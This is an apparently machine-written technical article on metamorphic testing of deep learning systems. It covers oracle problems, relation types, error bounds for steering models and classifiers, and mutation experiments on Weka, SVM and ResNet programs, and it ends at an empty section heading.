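# Metamorphic testing of deep learning systems: image classifiers, driving models and numerical libraries

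## Testing software when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows what the correct output should be. The tester runs a program, changes the input in a controlled way, runs the program again and checks that the two outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Researchers now also apply it to deep learning systems, which are programs built around neural networks. According to *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Chen also co-authored, metamorphic testing is the only new testing method to have entered an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades.

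In software testing, an oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output for a given input is correct. For a payroll program, the oracle can be a clerk who checks the results with a calculator. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues define the oracle problem as a situation in which no oracle exists or using one takes too much time or money.

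The right answer for a deep learning system can be expensive to find, or there may be no single right answer. When an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, returns "truck" for an unlabelled photograph, someone has to look at the picture to check the answer. Doing this for a million photographs is expensive, and Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, note that companies usually pay outside firms to do it. A driving model that turns a camera frame into a steering angle is harder to check because no single angle is correct. If the model steers four degrees to the left on a gentle bend where a human driver steered three, both angles may keep the car safely in its lane.

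### One relation, two runs

A tester can check a program that computes sin x without an oracle, such as a table of correct values. Suppose the program returns 0.943818 for the input 1.234. The tester cannot tell whether this is right, but because sin(π − x) = sin x, the program should return the same result for the input 1.907593, which is π − 1.234.

A faulty program might add up the usual series for the sine, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, but stop after the third term. For 1.234 it returns 0.944665, which looks plausible. For 1.907593 it returns 0.961164. The difference of about 0.0165 is far too large to be rounding error, so the tester can tell that the program is faulty without knowing the sine of either number.

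In the vocabulary of the field, 1.234 is the source input and 1.907593 the follow-up input. The identity is the metamorphic relation, and a pair of runs that breaks it by more than the allowed tolerance is a violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, a paper on testing driving models, give the general form. Let p be the function that the program ought to compute, f_I a map that changes inputs and f_O a map that changes outputs. The relation is then

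p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i.

The tester replaces p with the actual program and checks the equation on as many inputs as time allows. In the worked example, f_I(x) = π − x and f_O leaves the output unchanged. For another identity, sin(−x) = −sin x, both maps reverse the sign.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review that shares its main title with the 1998 report, define a metamorphic relation more broadly, as any necessary property of the target function that involves two or more inputs and their outputs. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from the function itself. This definition includes cases that the equation above leaves out. For instance, if the shortest path from a to b runs through c, then the distances from a to c and from c to b must add up to the distance from a to b, and the tester needs the first output before choosing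 c. The definition excludes properties that concern only one input at a time, such as the fact that every sine lies between −1 and 1.

A program that always returned half the true sine would still satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x for every input, so passing this test is much weaker evidence that a program is correct than failing it is that the program has a bug.

### From passed tests to new ones

In their 1998 report, Chen and colleagues objected that testers focused on the tests a program failed and wasted the ones it passed. They proposed assuming that the program still had a bug despite its correct-looking output, and using the passed test to build the next one, aimed at mistakes programmers commonly make in that kind of software.

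Their first example is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The faulty version skips one element whenever it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and the number 25, it correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program reports both as missing.

Another example, a faulty solver for systems of linear equations, is closer to present practice. Swapping two equations cannot change the solution. The solver handles one system of three equations correctly, and substituting its answer back into the equations confirms it. When the second and third equations are swapped, the solver reports that no solution exists. Substitution was an easy oracle to use here, but it would not have revealed the fault on the original input.

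No practical oracle exists for the shortest path through a large network, since the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the network's size. But if the network has no one-way links, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. Chen and colleagues wrote in the 2018 review that metamorphic testing began as a way of generating tests and that its value for the oracle problem became clear soon afterwards. But the 1998 text already lists testing without an oracle among the method's uses, with the shortest path as its example.

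### Four kinds of relation

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same after the input changes. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008), a thesis proposal at Columbia University, gives the example of standard deviation, which measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Reordering the numbers must not change the result.

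A directional relation requires the output to change in a stated way. For example, if the tester doubles every number in the set, the standard deviation must also double. Other directional relations specify only the direction of the change, such as a decrease in a car's speed.

Testers can check set inclusion in programs that return collections. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues take a database query that fetches all records meeting at least one of several conditions. When the tester drops one of the conditions, the new result must be a subset of the old one. Search engines allow a similar check on the number of results. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) states that a search for "software" must always return more results than a search for "software testing". Li and colleagues, recounting earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, require only that the narrower search return no more results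 than the broader one. The weaker requirement is right. If both searches match the same pages, equal counts are correct, but the stricter requirement would raise a false alarm.

Statistical relations hold for averages over many runs or many inputs. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, Ding and colleagues tested a classifier of cell images, expecting that adding 10 per cent more training images to each category would not affect its accuracy. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting values, so accuracy varies a little between runs even when the training images stay the same, and the tester has to compare groups of runs. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, notes that a statistical oracle cannot decide whether a single test case has passed and that its decisions may be wrong.

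### First uses on learning programs

Programs that learn from data fit the method well, because people run them to get answers they do not already have. Murphy and colleagues at Columbia made this connection early, in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). They listed six changes to the input data whose effect a tester can often predict: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing their order, adding an item and removing one. The paper's abstract mentions test results, and Murphy recounts them in the thesis proposal, although Zhang and colleagues describe the work in their survey as unevaluated at first.

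The tests covered three programs. Two of them, MartiRank and SVM-Light, learn from examples with known answers. The third, PAYL, learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alert when something unusual arrives. The tests on PAYL exposed two defects. In one, it raised the wrong type of alert, and in the other, it failed to raise an alert when it should have.

SVM-Light's output changed when the testers shuffled the training examples, although in theory the algorithm gives the same answer for any order. A researcher who knew the program explained that, to save time, it works through the data in chunks, merges the results and stops once further improvement becomes small. Murphy rightly counts this as a departure from expected behaviour, but the developers took the shortcut on purpose, which the testers could not have learned from the check. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) extended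 the approach in *Application of Metamorphic Testing to Supervised Classifiers* with relations specific to particular classifiers.

### Trained networks and what counts as a bug

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose tool DeepTest checks steering networks on altered images, point out that no programmer writes this logic by hand. A training procedure adjusts the weights to fit a large set of labelled examples, and the weights stay fixed after training. A classification network returns a category, such as "truck", and a regression network returns a number, such as a steering angle. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines a model's correctness as the probability that its output matches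 the true label on future data. A classifier with 95 per cent correctness is expected to mislabel about one picture in twenty, so a single wrong output is not enough to show that it has a bug.

It may still be a symptom of a coding error, where the software does not compute what its designers specified. Murphy describes one in RapidMiner, a data-mining package. When an example appeared twice in the training data instead of once, the confidence value that the program attached to its classification should have halved (in this program a lower value meant more confidence). A mistake in a normalisation step prevented this. The developers already knew of the defect and corrected it in a later release.

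A learned weakness is in the network's weights, not its code. A driving model's code may be correct and its outputs still poor on wet roads because the training data contained few of them. To fix this, Tian and colleagues suggest adding the failing inputs to the training data and possibly changing the network's structure.

A violation does not show whether the model learned badly or the code is wrong. If the steering angle jumps when rain is added to the picture, the cause may be too little training data or a routine that scales the pixel values wrongly. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call both of these bugs and look for them in the data, the learning program and the framework (the library of numerical routines underneath). Separating the two helps in judging evidence, because the relations used to find them have different justifications. The identity sin(π − x) = sin x follows from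 the definition of the sine, so a violation beyond rounding error proves a fault. The requirement that the steering angle stay the same in the rain comes from people's knowledge of driving, not from a theorem about neural networks.

The notation in *DeepRoad* shows the difference. For the sine, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the mathematical function from the program that implements it. For driving they write the relation directly for the network, as DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i), where i is a camera image and τ a change of weather. They then relax it, since a slightly different angle may still be safe, and count a violation only when

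|DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| > ε.

The number of violations depends partly on the error bound ε, which the tester chooses, and partly on label preservation, the assumption that the transformed image has the same correct answer as the original. If the added snow hides the lane markings, a careful driver might steer differently, and the violation would be a false alarm. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe false positives as rare in traditional testing but prevalent in machine learning testing, which they attribute to the difficulty of obtaining reliable oracles.

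### Differential testing, test-set accuracy and adversarial examples

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two or more implementations or models and looks for disagreement. Chen and colleagues do not count this as a metamorphic relation because a metamorphic relation needs at least two different inputs. Murphy points out that a second implementation may not exist, or that its programmers may have made the same mistakes as the first team.

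Accuracy is the share of examples in a held-out test set that a model gets right, so measuring it requires a known answer for every example. A metamorphic check needs no new labels and can test conditions missing from the test set. However, it only compares the model's outputs with each other, so a model that classifies a truck as a bird in both sunshine and rain will pass.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, usually by a change too small to notice. A model h resists such attacks at an input x if h(x) = h(x′) for every x′ within a small distance δ of x. This condition has the form of an invariance relation, but an attacker searches for the most damaging change within δ. A metamorphic tester usually picks a change that corresponds to something real, such as fog, even if it alters nearly every pixel.

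## What a passed or failed check can prove

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck", then labels it "bird" after the tester adds fog. If the fog leaves the correct answer unchanged, at least one of the labels is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply this logic to chess engines and other models whose individual answers people cannot easily judge. They look for a condition P on the inputs that guarantees a condition Q on the correct answers. When the inputs meet P, a violation of Q proves that at least one output is wrong, but outputs that satisfy Q may still be wrong.

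### How many mistakes the violations imply

Let V be the share of image pairs that violate the relation, E_source the classifier's error rate on the source images and E_follow-up its error rate on the transformed ones. If every pair keeps its label, each violation contains at least one mistake, so

V ≤ E_source + E_follow-up.

In practice a transformation changes the correct answer for some pairs, for instance when the fog hides the truck completely. Let p be the share of such pairs, which testers can estimate by asking people to look at the images. At worst, all of these pairs are violations in which both labels are correct. The remaining violations must each contain a mistake:

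E_source + E_follow-up ≥ V − p.

If V is 12 per cent and p is 3 per cent, the two error rates add up to at least 9 per cent, so one of them must be at least 4.5 per cent.

If the source images come from a labelled test set, the classifier's error rate on them can be used to bound its error rate on the foggy images. Suppose it gets 5 per cent of the source images wrong. Its error rate on the foggy images is then at least 12 − 5 − 3 = 4 per cent. It is at most 5 + 12 + 3 = 20 per cent, because a foggy image's label can be wrong only if the source label was wrong (5 per cent), the two labels differ (12 per cent) or the correct answer changed (3 per cent).

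Without labels, an upper limit on error needs some other assumption. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) deals with a related case, a classifier applied to unlabelled images from new conditions. The classifier's error on these images equals its error on the old, labelled images plus a term that depends on the missing labels. To limit that term, the method searches for a second classifier that disagrees with the first as much as possible on the new images and as little as possible on the old ones. It then assumes that the correct labels would not make the term larger than the second classifier does.

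### Consistent errors

A violation rate of zero (V = 0) puts no upper limit on a classifier's error rate. A classifier that labels every picture "truck" passes every invariance relation because its answer never changes, yet it mislabels 90% of the pictures in a collection with ten equally common categories.

If all labels are preserved, the exact count is

E_source + E_follow-up = V + D + 2C,

where D is the share of pairs with two different wrong labels and C the share with the same wrong label twice. The tester observes only V. If V is 12 per cent, D is 1 per cent and C is 4 per cent, the error rates add up to 21 per cent, nearly twice what the violations alone would suggest. The pairs counted in C are consistent errors: wrong answers that stay fixed, or change, exactly as the relation demands. A classifier can also reach the right label for a bad reason, such as the road under the truck.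 Both labels are then correct, and the weakness stays hidden until a truck appears somewhere else.

V is only an estimate. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs produce no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Random choice can also miss the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for chess positions that an engine evaluated inconsistently, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random positions.

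For some relations, mathematicians have proved what a low violation rate guarantees. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld studied functions that take a string of bits and return a single bit. Their relation is f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where + means adding bit by bit without carrying. The functions that always satisfy it, called linear functions, add up a fixed selection of the input bits. According to the lecture notes *Linearity Testing*, a function that breaks the relation for a share V of random pairs differs from some linear function on at most 4.5 × V of all inputs. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, studies how high the violation rate must be when a function differs from the nearest linear one on a given share of inputs.

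If the program violates the relation in 1 per cent of checks, it agrees with some linear function on at least 95.5 per cent of inputs. But it may be the wrong linear function. For example, a program that should add the first and second bits but adds the first and third never violates the relation, yet it gives the wrong answer for half of all inputs.

### Steering angles and constant bias

For a driving model, write the output as f(x) = g(x) + e(x), where g is the correct steering angle and e the error. Several angles may be safe, so g can stand for the middle of the safe range. If a change of weather τ leaves the correct angle unchanged, g cancels out of the comparison:

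f(τx) − f(x) = e(τx) − e(x).

The result of the check depends only on the difference between the errors in the two predictions. If the predicted steering angles for the dry and rainy frames differ by 10°, at least one of them is 5° or more from the correct angle.

A model might always steer 8° too far to the right, perhaps because a badly calibrated sensor recorded the angles in its training data. It would pass every weather test because its error is the same in sunshine and rain, even though it would steer off a straight road.

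A mirror image exposes this fault. When the tester flips a frame from left to right, a left bend becomes a right bend, and the correct angle keeps its size but changes its sign. With M for the flip, the directional relation is f(Mx) = −f(x). For a model with a constant bias b, the correct angles cancel and the two biases add up:

f(Mx) + f(x) = 2b.

Suppose the correct steering angle on a gentle left bend is −3°, counting right as positive. The biased model returns 5°. The relation then requires −5° on the mirrored frame, but the model returns 11°, so the two outputs sum to 16°.

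A model that always steers half as far as it should passes the mirror test, because halving two opposite angles leaves them opposite. It also passes the weather tests, yet on a bend that needs 20° it steers 10° and runs wide. A model that always steers by the correct amount but in the wrong direction would also pass both kinds of test.

### When the relation itself is wrong

Mirroring is valid only where left and right are interchangeable. In a country that drives on the right, the mirror image of a car in its proper lane shows a car on the wrong side of the road. The correct response is to move back to the right, so a model that reversed its original steering angle would be wrong. The relation is safer on a single-lane road, or for a model whose only task is to stay in its current lane.

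Similarly, Fluri and colleagues rotate and mirror the chess board only in positions without pawns or castling, because pawns move in one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook started. For positions with pawns, they instead use a relation that swaps the pieces of White and Black.

A correct program can violate a relation that its users expect to hold. In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues describe tests of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by looking at the most similar examples. Users expected that the order in which the categories were listed would not matter, but the algorithm does not have this property, so a correct implementation violated the relation. Chen and colleagues still consider such a violation useful because, although it does not reveal a coding error, it shows that the software may not suit its users. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), a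 paper on the reasons for violations, treats a violation as a sign that a fault is very likely, not as proof of one.

### Choosing a tolerance

Rounding error determines the tolerance for the sine program, but the tester of a steering model has to judge how much a careful driver's steering angle might vary between the two frames.

Tightening the tolerance catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. *GenMorph* (2023), which presents a tool that generates relations for Java programs, uses *false positive* for a correct run that fails the check and *false negative* for an incorrect run that passes. In the mirror test, a constant bias counts as a violation only if it is larger than half the tolerance, so the model with the 8° bias passes when the tolerance is 20°. To catch a bias of 1°, the tester must set the tolerance below 2°, and then a harmless difference of 3° also counts as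 a violation.

The failure rate in a metamorphic test can depend heavily on the tolerance chosen. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. The engine rates each position between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. When they rotated or reflected the positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of them, by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. The rating should stay exactly the same under these transformations, so every change is an error, and the tolerance only separates large errors from small ones.

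Fluri and colleagues' test of the engine's recommended moves, however, needs some tolerance to avoid false alarms. Playing the best move should leave the rating roughly the same, but a small change is legitimate because less of the game remains uncertain. In general, they prefer relations that always hold, so that every violation is a real mistake, and accept that they will find fewer mistakes that way.

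*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* proposes seven relations for networks that the tester retrains for each run, and checks the relations with statistical tests. The significance level then serves as the tolerance. At the usual level of 5 per cent, 100 checks on a correct program would produce about five false alarms.

### Which of the two outputs is wrong

A failed check doesn't show whether the model was wrong on the original image, the altered one or both, because the relation only compares the two outputs. If the steering angle rises by 10° when the tester adds rain, the model may have been right in the dry and 10° off in the rain, 10° off in the dry and right in the rain, or 5° off in opposite directions on the two frames.

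Testers who try to repair the model may add the rainy frame to the training data, labelled with the angle the model gave for the dry frame. If that angle was wrong, this trains the model to repeat the error.

Checking several relations together can help narrow down which output is wrong. Chen and colleagues outline a scheme that runs the source input and three follow-up inputs, then rates outputs involved in no violation as the most trustworthy. They warn that it can reject a correct output and select a wrong one. For instance, if a classifier calls a truck a bird in the original photograph, in rain and in snow, but recognises it in fog, the scheme favours "bird".

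When two outputs conflict, outside knowledge is a more reliable way to find the mistake than the outputs alone. In a position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at zero. The two estimates don't show which one is wrong, but Fluri and colleagues identify the move as a blunder that gives White an opportunity for checkmate.

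### Combining relations

Different relations miss different faults. Suppose the tester can also alter a frame so that the car appears to have moved sideways by a known distance, and can calculate that the correct angle rises by 6°. The table shows how far each faulty model would depart from each of the three relations.

| Fault in the model | Change of weather | Mirror image | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|
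| Always 8° too far right | 0° | 16° | 0° |
| Steers half as far as it should | 0° | 0° | 3° |
| Steers the opposite way | 0° | 0° | 12° |
| Turns 5° too sharply on every bend | 0° | 0° | 0° |

The mirror and shift tests together catch the first three faults. The last fault passes all three tests because the extra 5° stays the same in the rain, changes sign in the mirror image and is unaffected by the shift, as long as a left bend remains a left bend.

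Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, study how to choose the smallest set of relations that catches every fault on a given list. They prove that this problem is equivalent to Set Cover, for which no fast exact method is known. A simple approximation is to keep adding the relation that catches the most faults not yet caught. For a list of q faults, the resulting set is at most 1 + ln q times as large as the smallest possible set, or about 5.6 times for 100 faults.

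The paper shows that testers can safely save effort by sorting the faults into classes and checking one representative of each, if every relation that catches the representative also catches the other faults in its class. Otherwise, the chosen set may miss some of them. The guarantee covers only the faults on the list. For the first three faults in the table, the mirror and the shift form a complete set, and the weather test adds nothing. With the fourth fault added, no selection from these relations is complete.

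How well a few relations do in practice depends on the faults that actually occur. Liu and colleagues measured this on five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, using 4,733 mutants, which are copies of a program with one bug inserted on purpose. University students with three hours of training found 99 valid relations. The researchers compared the relations with two other ways of testing. One could notice only crashes, while the other used the correct version of the program as an oracle. Their measure is

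(n_MT − n_crash) / (n_oracle − n_crash),

where each n is the number of mutants that a method caught. A value of 0 means that metamorphic testing did no better than watching for crashes, and a value of 1 means that it did as well as the oracle.

Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. Randomly chosen sets needed an average of three to six relations to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Four assessors sorted the relations into groups of similar ones, and sets drawn from different groups caught more mutants overall than random sets of the same size, although the average gain was not statistically significant for two of the five programs. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) likewise notes that some relations tend to find the same faults, and proposes ranking relations by what they caught in earlier versions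 of a program.

These encouraging results for ordinary code do not carry over directly to trained networks. A mutant contains one small coding error, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, which often affects some inputs more than others. But a badly calibrated sensor affects every training example in the same way, so the network can learn the kind of uniform error that invariance relations miss.

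To help testers choose relations, *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) proposes judging each one by how much code runs for some of its inputs but not others. This makes sense for a program with many branches, but an ordinary image network performs the same operations on every picture of a given size, so the measure would hardly distinguish one relation from another.

A model can improve on one relation and get worse on another. Fluri and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, the two probabilities clearly failed to add up to one in 2.9 per cent of cases, down from 10.9 per cent, but clear disagreements between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

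Testers can also chain relations, for example by adding rain to a frame and then mirroring the result. This takes two runs instead of the three needed to check the steps separately. In their survey of relation generation, Li and colleagues report that chained relations usually detected faults more efficiently in experiments, and that Qiu and colleagues found conditions under which a chain must detect more than its parts. But a chained check can miss errors on the intermediate frame. If a model's steering angle is correct on the dry frame and the mirrored rainy frame but 5° off on the unmirrored rainy frame, both separate checks show a 5° discrepancy, while the chained check passes.

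### A few known answers

Knowing the correct answer for even one input may expose a fault that many relations miss. The program that returns half the true sine gives 0.5 for sin(π/2), where the correct value is 1. One labelled frame of a sharp bend exposes any of the four steering faults in the table if the error exceeds the tolerance. Two labelled pictures from different categories expose the classifier that calls everything a truck.

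Relations can extend known answers to other inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program proved to satisfy f(kx) = k f(x) for every nonzero whole number k. If the output for 2 is correct, the outputs for 4, 6, 8 and so on must be correct too. The weaker relation f(−x) = −f(x) is easier to prove and still doubles the number of inputs that each known answer covers.

A metamorphic test can show that an image classifier's output is correct without a proof about the whole network. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph correctly and adding fog doesn't change the correct label. If the classifier gives the foggy version the same label, that output is correct too. With 1,000 correctly classified photographs and ten weather changes, a tester can check 10,000 more outputs without labelling the new images, but must still confirm that the changes preserve the original labels. A mismatch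 also shows which output is wrong, because the output for the original photograph is known to be correct.

Liu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why a few relations might replace an oracle, but it better supports the use of anchors, which are inputs with known outputs. They consider a program that computes the wrong polynomial. If neither the correct polynomial nor the wrong one has a degree above 3, the two agree on at most three inputs, so checking four known values is certain to reveal the mistake, and checking one or two at random probably will. They treat each known value as analogous to a metamorphic relation. But a known value is an oracle for one input, while a relation can hold for both polynomials at every input. For example, f(−x) = −f(x) holds for both x³ and 2x³, so it can't reveal that a program computes one instead of the other.

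A labelled input helps check only the inputs that the relations connect to it. Testing a driving model on a labelled frame of an open road in sunshine, and on all the rainy and mirrored versions of that frame, gives no information about how the model steers in a tunnel.

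## Experiments with planted bugs

To measure how many bugs a set of relations catches, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. They create these programs through mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one planted bug. A test that exposes a mutant "kills" it, and the share of mutants killed is the mutation score. In metamorphic testing, a test kills a mutant when the mutant violates a relation that the original program satisfies.

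Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Researchers try to remove these equivalent mutants before calculating the mutation score. They also discard mutants that crash, since anyone would notice a crash without a metamorphic relation. Often only a small fraction of the mutants remains, so the score depends heavily on which ones they discard.

### Bugs in older classifiers

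Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, planted bugs in the k-nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes classifiers from Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. Naive Bayes estimates how probable each attribute value is within each category and picks the category that fits best. After removing mutants (the buggy versions) that crashed or failed to compile, they had 24 for nearest-neighbour and 26 for naive Bayes. The metamorphic relations detected 19 and 20 of these, respectively.

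Xie and colleagues also report higher scores, 90.5 and 90.9 per cent, which exclude seven undetected bugs as equivalent to the original code under the inputs and settings they used. In the three nearest-neighbour cases, the tests never ran the altered line. Excluding those three is generous, because the tests still failed to detect the bugs.

One mutant shows that metamorphic relations can expose a bug that has little effect on accuracy. The nearest-neighbour program measures the distance between two examples by adding up the squared differences of their attributes. The mutant overwrites the running total instead of adding to it, so only the last attribute counts. On data with clear differences between the categories, it misclassified only 1.55 per cent of examples, against 0.06 per cent for the correct program. Permuting the attributes puts a different one last, which changed the prediction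 in 7.67 per cent of test pairs. Multiplying all values by one constant and adding another never exposed the bug, because the wrong distances stay in the same order.

Five of the naive Bayes mutants had the same error rate as the original on these data, 0.07 per cent, and the metamorphic relations detected all five.

The unmodified naive Bayes program also violated some relations. One cause was that Weka rounds attribute values before using them, and another was that it gives a small probability to categories absent from the training data. Xie and colleagues count both as defects. The rounding can change predictions for no good reason, but whether the small probabilities are a defect is debatable, because they come from a standard smoothing technique that the developers chose on purpose.

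In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) repeated the nearest-neighbour experiment with the same 11 relations and far more mutants. The relations killed only 105 of 709 mutants, or 14.8 per cent, compared with 79 per cent in the earlier study. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier study used too narrow a selection of code changes.

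The larger number of mutants may be part of the reason, but it cannot by itself explain the drop. In their random samples of 100 mutants from each of two tools, the relations killed 43.6 and 35.1 per cent, and a random sample should on average score the same as the pool it comes from.

The number of test inputs probably matters as well. Xie and colleagues ran 300 source inputs per relation, while Saha and Kanewala used ten in their experiments on samples. If a mutant violates a relation in 2 per cent of pairs, 300 inputs will almost certainly expose it, but ten will expose it 18 per cent of the time.

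### Four relations for a support vector machine

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) extended these experiments to a deep network. The aim was to find coding errors rather than learned weaknesses, so many of the relations involve changing the training and test data in the same way and retraining the classifier.

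They started with a simpler program, a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits. Each image consists of 64 brightness values. The machine learns a boundary between two categories and gives an image x the score

D(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here the xᵢ are the training images, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the category, and training determines the numbers αᵢ and b. The kernel K measures how similar two images are. The linear kernel is K(x, z) = Σ xⱼzⱼ, and the radial (RBF) kernel is K(x, z) = exp(−γ Σ (xⱼ − zⱼ)²). The four relations are:

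- Permuting the 64 values in the same way in every training and test image leaves all scores unchanged.
- Changing the order of the training images leaves all scores unchanged.
- Adding the same constant to every value in all images leaves all scores unchanged (radial kernel only).
- Multiplying a test image by 2 and by 3 changes its score in equal steps, so D(2x) − D(x) = D(3x) − D(2x) (linear kernel only).

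The first relation holds because the permutation only changes the order in which the linear kernel adds its 64 products and the radial kernel its 64 squared differences, so the sums stay the same. Training and scoring use the images only through the kernel K. Training therefore solves the same problem as before, and every score stays the same.

MutPy, a general mutation tool for Python, produced 52 mutants of the linear-kernel version and 50 of the radial-kernel version. After Dwarakanath and colleagues removed those that crashed or had no effect on the output, the same six remained for both kernels. All six read the label from the wrong column of the data file. In one, MutPy had deleted a minus sign, so the program used a pixel's brightness as the label instead of the digit in the last column.

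Permuting the features exposed all six planted bugs, because it moved a different pixel into the column that the program wrongly used as the label. With the linear kernel, neither reordering the training images nor scaling the test images exposed any of them. A program that learns to predict the wrong column is still a working support vector machine, so it satisfies both relations.

### Four relations for a deep network

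For the deep network, Dwarakanath and colleagues used TensorFlow's official version of ResNet, an image classifier with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layers that follow. Their dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

Two of their relations need no retraining. Before classifying an image x, the program subtracts the mean μ(x) of its values and divides by their standard deviation σ(x). Multiplying the image by a positive constant k therefore makes no difference:

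(kx − μ(kx)) / σ(kx) = (x − μ(x)) / σ(x).

Normalising the image beforehand makes no difference either, because its mean is then already 0 and its standard deviation 1. Both relations are exact apart from rounding.

For the other two relations, the tester changes all the training and test images and retrains the network. One permutes the red, green and blue channels, which gives six versions of the data. The other transposes or rotates every image, which gives eight versions including the original. The tester can't shuffle the pixels freely, as was possible with the support vector machine, because the network's convolutional layers detect patterns among neighbouring pixels.

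The justification for permuting the channels is that for every network trained on the original data, there is an equally good one for the permuted data. The first layer combines the colours of each pixel as r·w_r + g·w_g + b·w_b, so swapping the red and blue channels along with their weights leaves the sum unchanged. But training may not find the equivalent network, because the gradients depend on the data. From the same starting weights, the two runs move in different directions and can end up with different networks.

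### Random training and the choice of threshold

The randomness of training is a second obstacle to exact relations. Dwarakanath and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers from which the program generates its random values, so that training started from the same weights each time. Training was then repeatable on an ordinary processor (CPU) but not on a graphics processor (GPU), so they ran everything on CPUs.

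Training on all of CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, took about 105 hours. The experiment therefore used only a tenth of the data, 5,029 training and 1,010 test images, and each training run took about ten hours. The whole study needed 392 training runs, or 163 days of computing.

To decide whether a mutant violated one of the retraining relations, they recorded the test loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. At each recorded step they calculated the standard deviation of the loss across all versions of the data. They counted the mutant as caught if the largest standard deviation exceeded 9.

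The correct ResNet reached 4.8 with permuted colour channels and 3.6 with transposed or rotated images. The lowest value for a caught bug was 9.1, so any threshold between 5 and 9 would have given the same number of catches.

But a tester who receives a program of unknown quality has no correct version from which to set the threshold. The 9 from this study can't be reused for every network either. On the same photographs, correct versions of three other networks (AlexNet, VGGNet and NIN) reached a spread of only 0.1 to 0.3, so with a threshold of 9 a bug could increase that spread thirtyfold and go undetected.

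### What the 71 per cent counts

MutPy produced 459 mutants of the ResNet program. Dwarakanath and colleagues removed those that crashed, those that did not affect the output and those that only changed settings such as the learning rate. Of the 16 that remained, some left out part of the training data, while others altered the loss function or swapped the training and test data. The metamorphic relations caught eight of the 16.

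| Relation | Needs retraining | ResNet mutants caught (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the colour channels | Yes | 4 |
| Transpose or rotate all images | Yes | 6 |
| Normalise the test images | No | 1 |
| Scale the test images | No | 2 |

The two quick relations found one bug that all the retraining had missed.

The study's headline detection rate is 71 per cent, or 20 of 28 mutants. This combines the eight detected in the deep network with 12 out of 12 for the support vector machine, but those 12 are six label-column bugs, each counted under two kernels. Counting each bug once gives 14 of 22, or 64 per cent, and even then the six are variants of a single mistake. The relevant figure for deep networks is 8 of 16, or 50 per cent, which is imprecise because there are so few mutants. If they were a random sample of possible bugs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 25 to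 75 per cent.

The program consists of two files. The relations caught eight of the 12 mutants in the file that handles the data and training, but none of the four in the file that defines the network's architecture. One of the four missed mutants pads the image data wrongly, which gives the network more adjustable weights than its designers intended.

A network with altered layers can still satisfy all four relations. Its first layer combines the colours in the same way as before, so the argument about exchanging weights still applies, and the normalisation happens before the image reaches the altered layers. The relations do not specify which architecture the designers wanted. For the padding bug, a better test would be to count the weights and compare the total with the published design.

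### Comparing groups of trained networks

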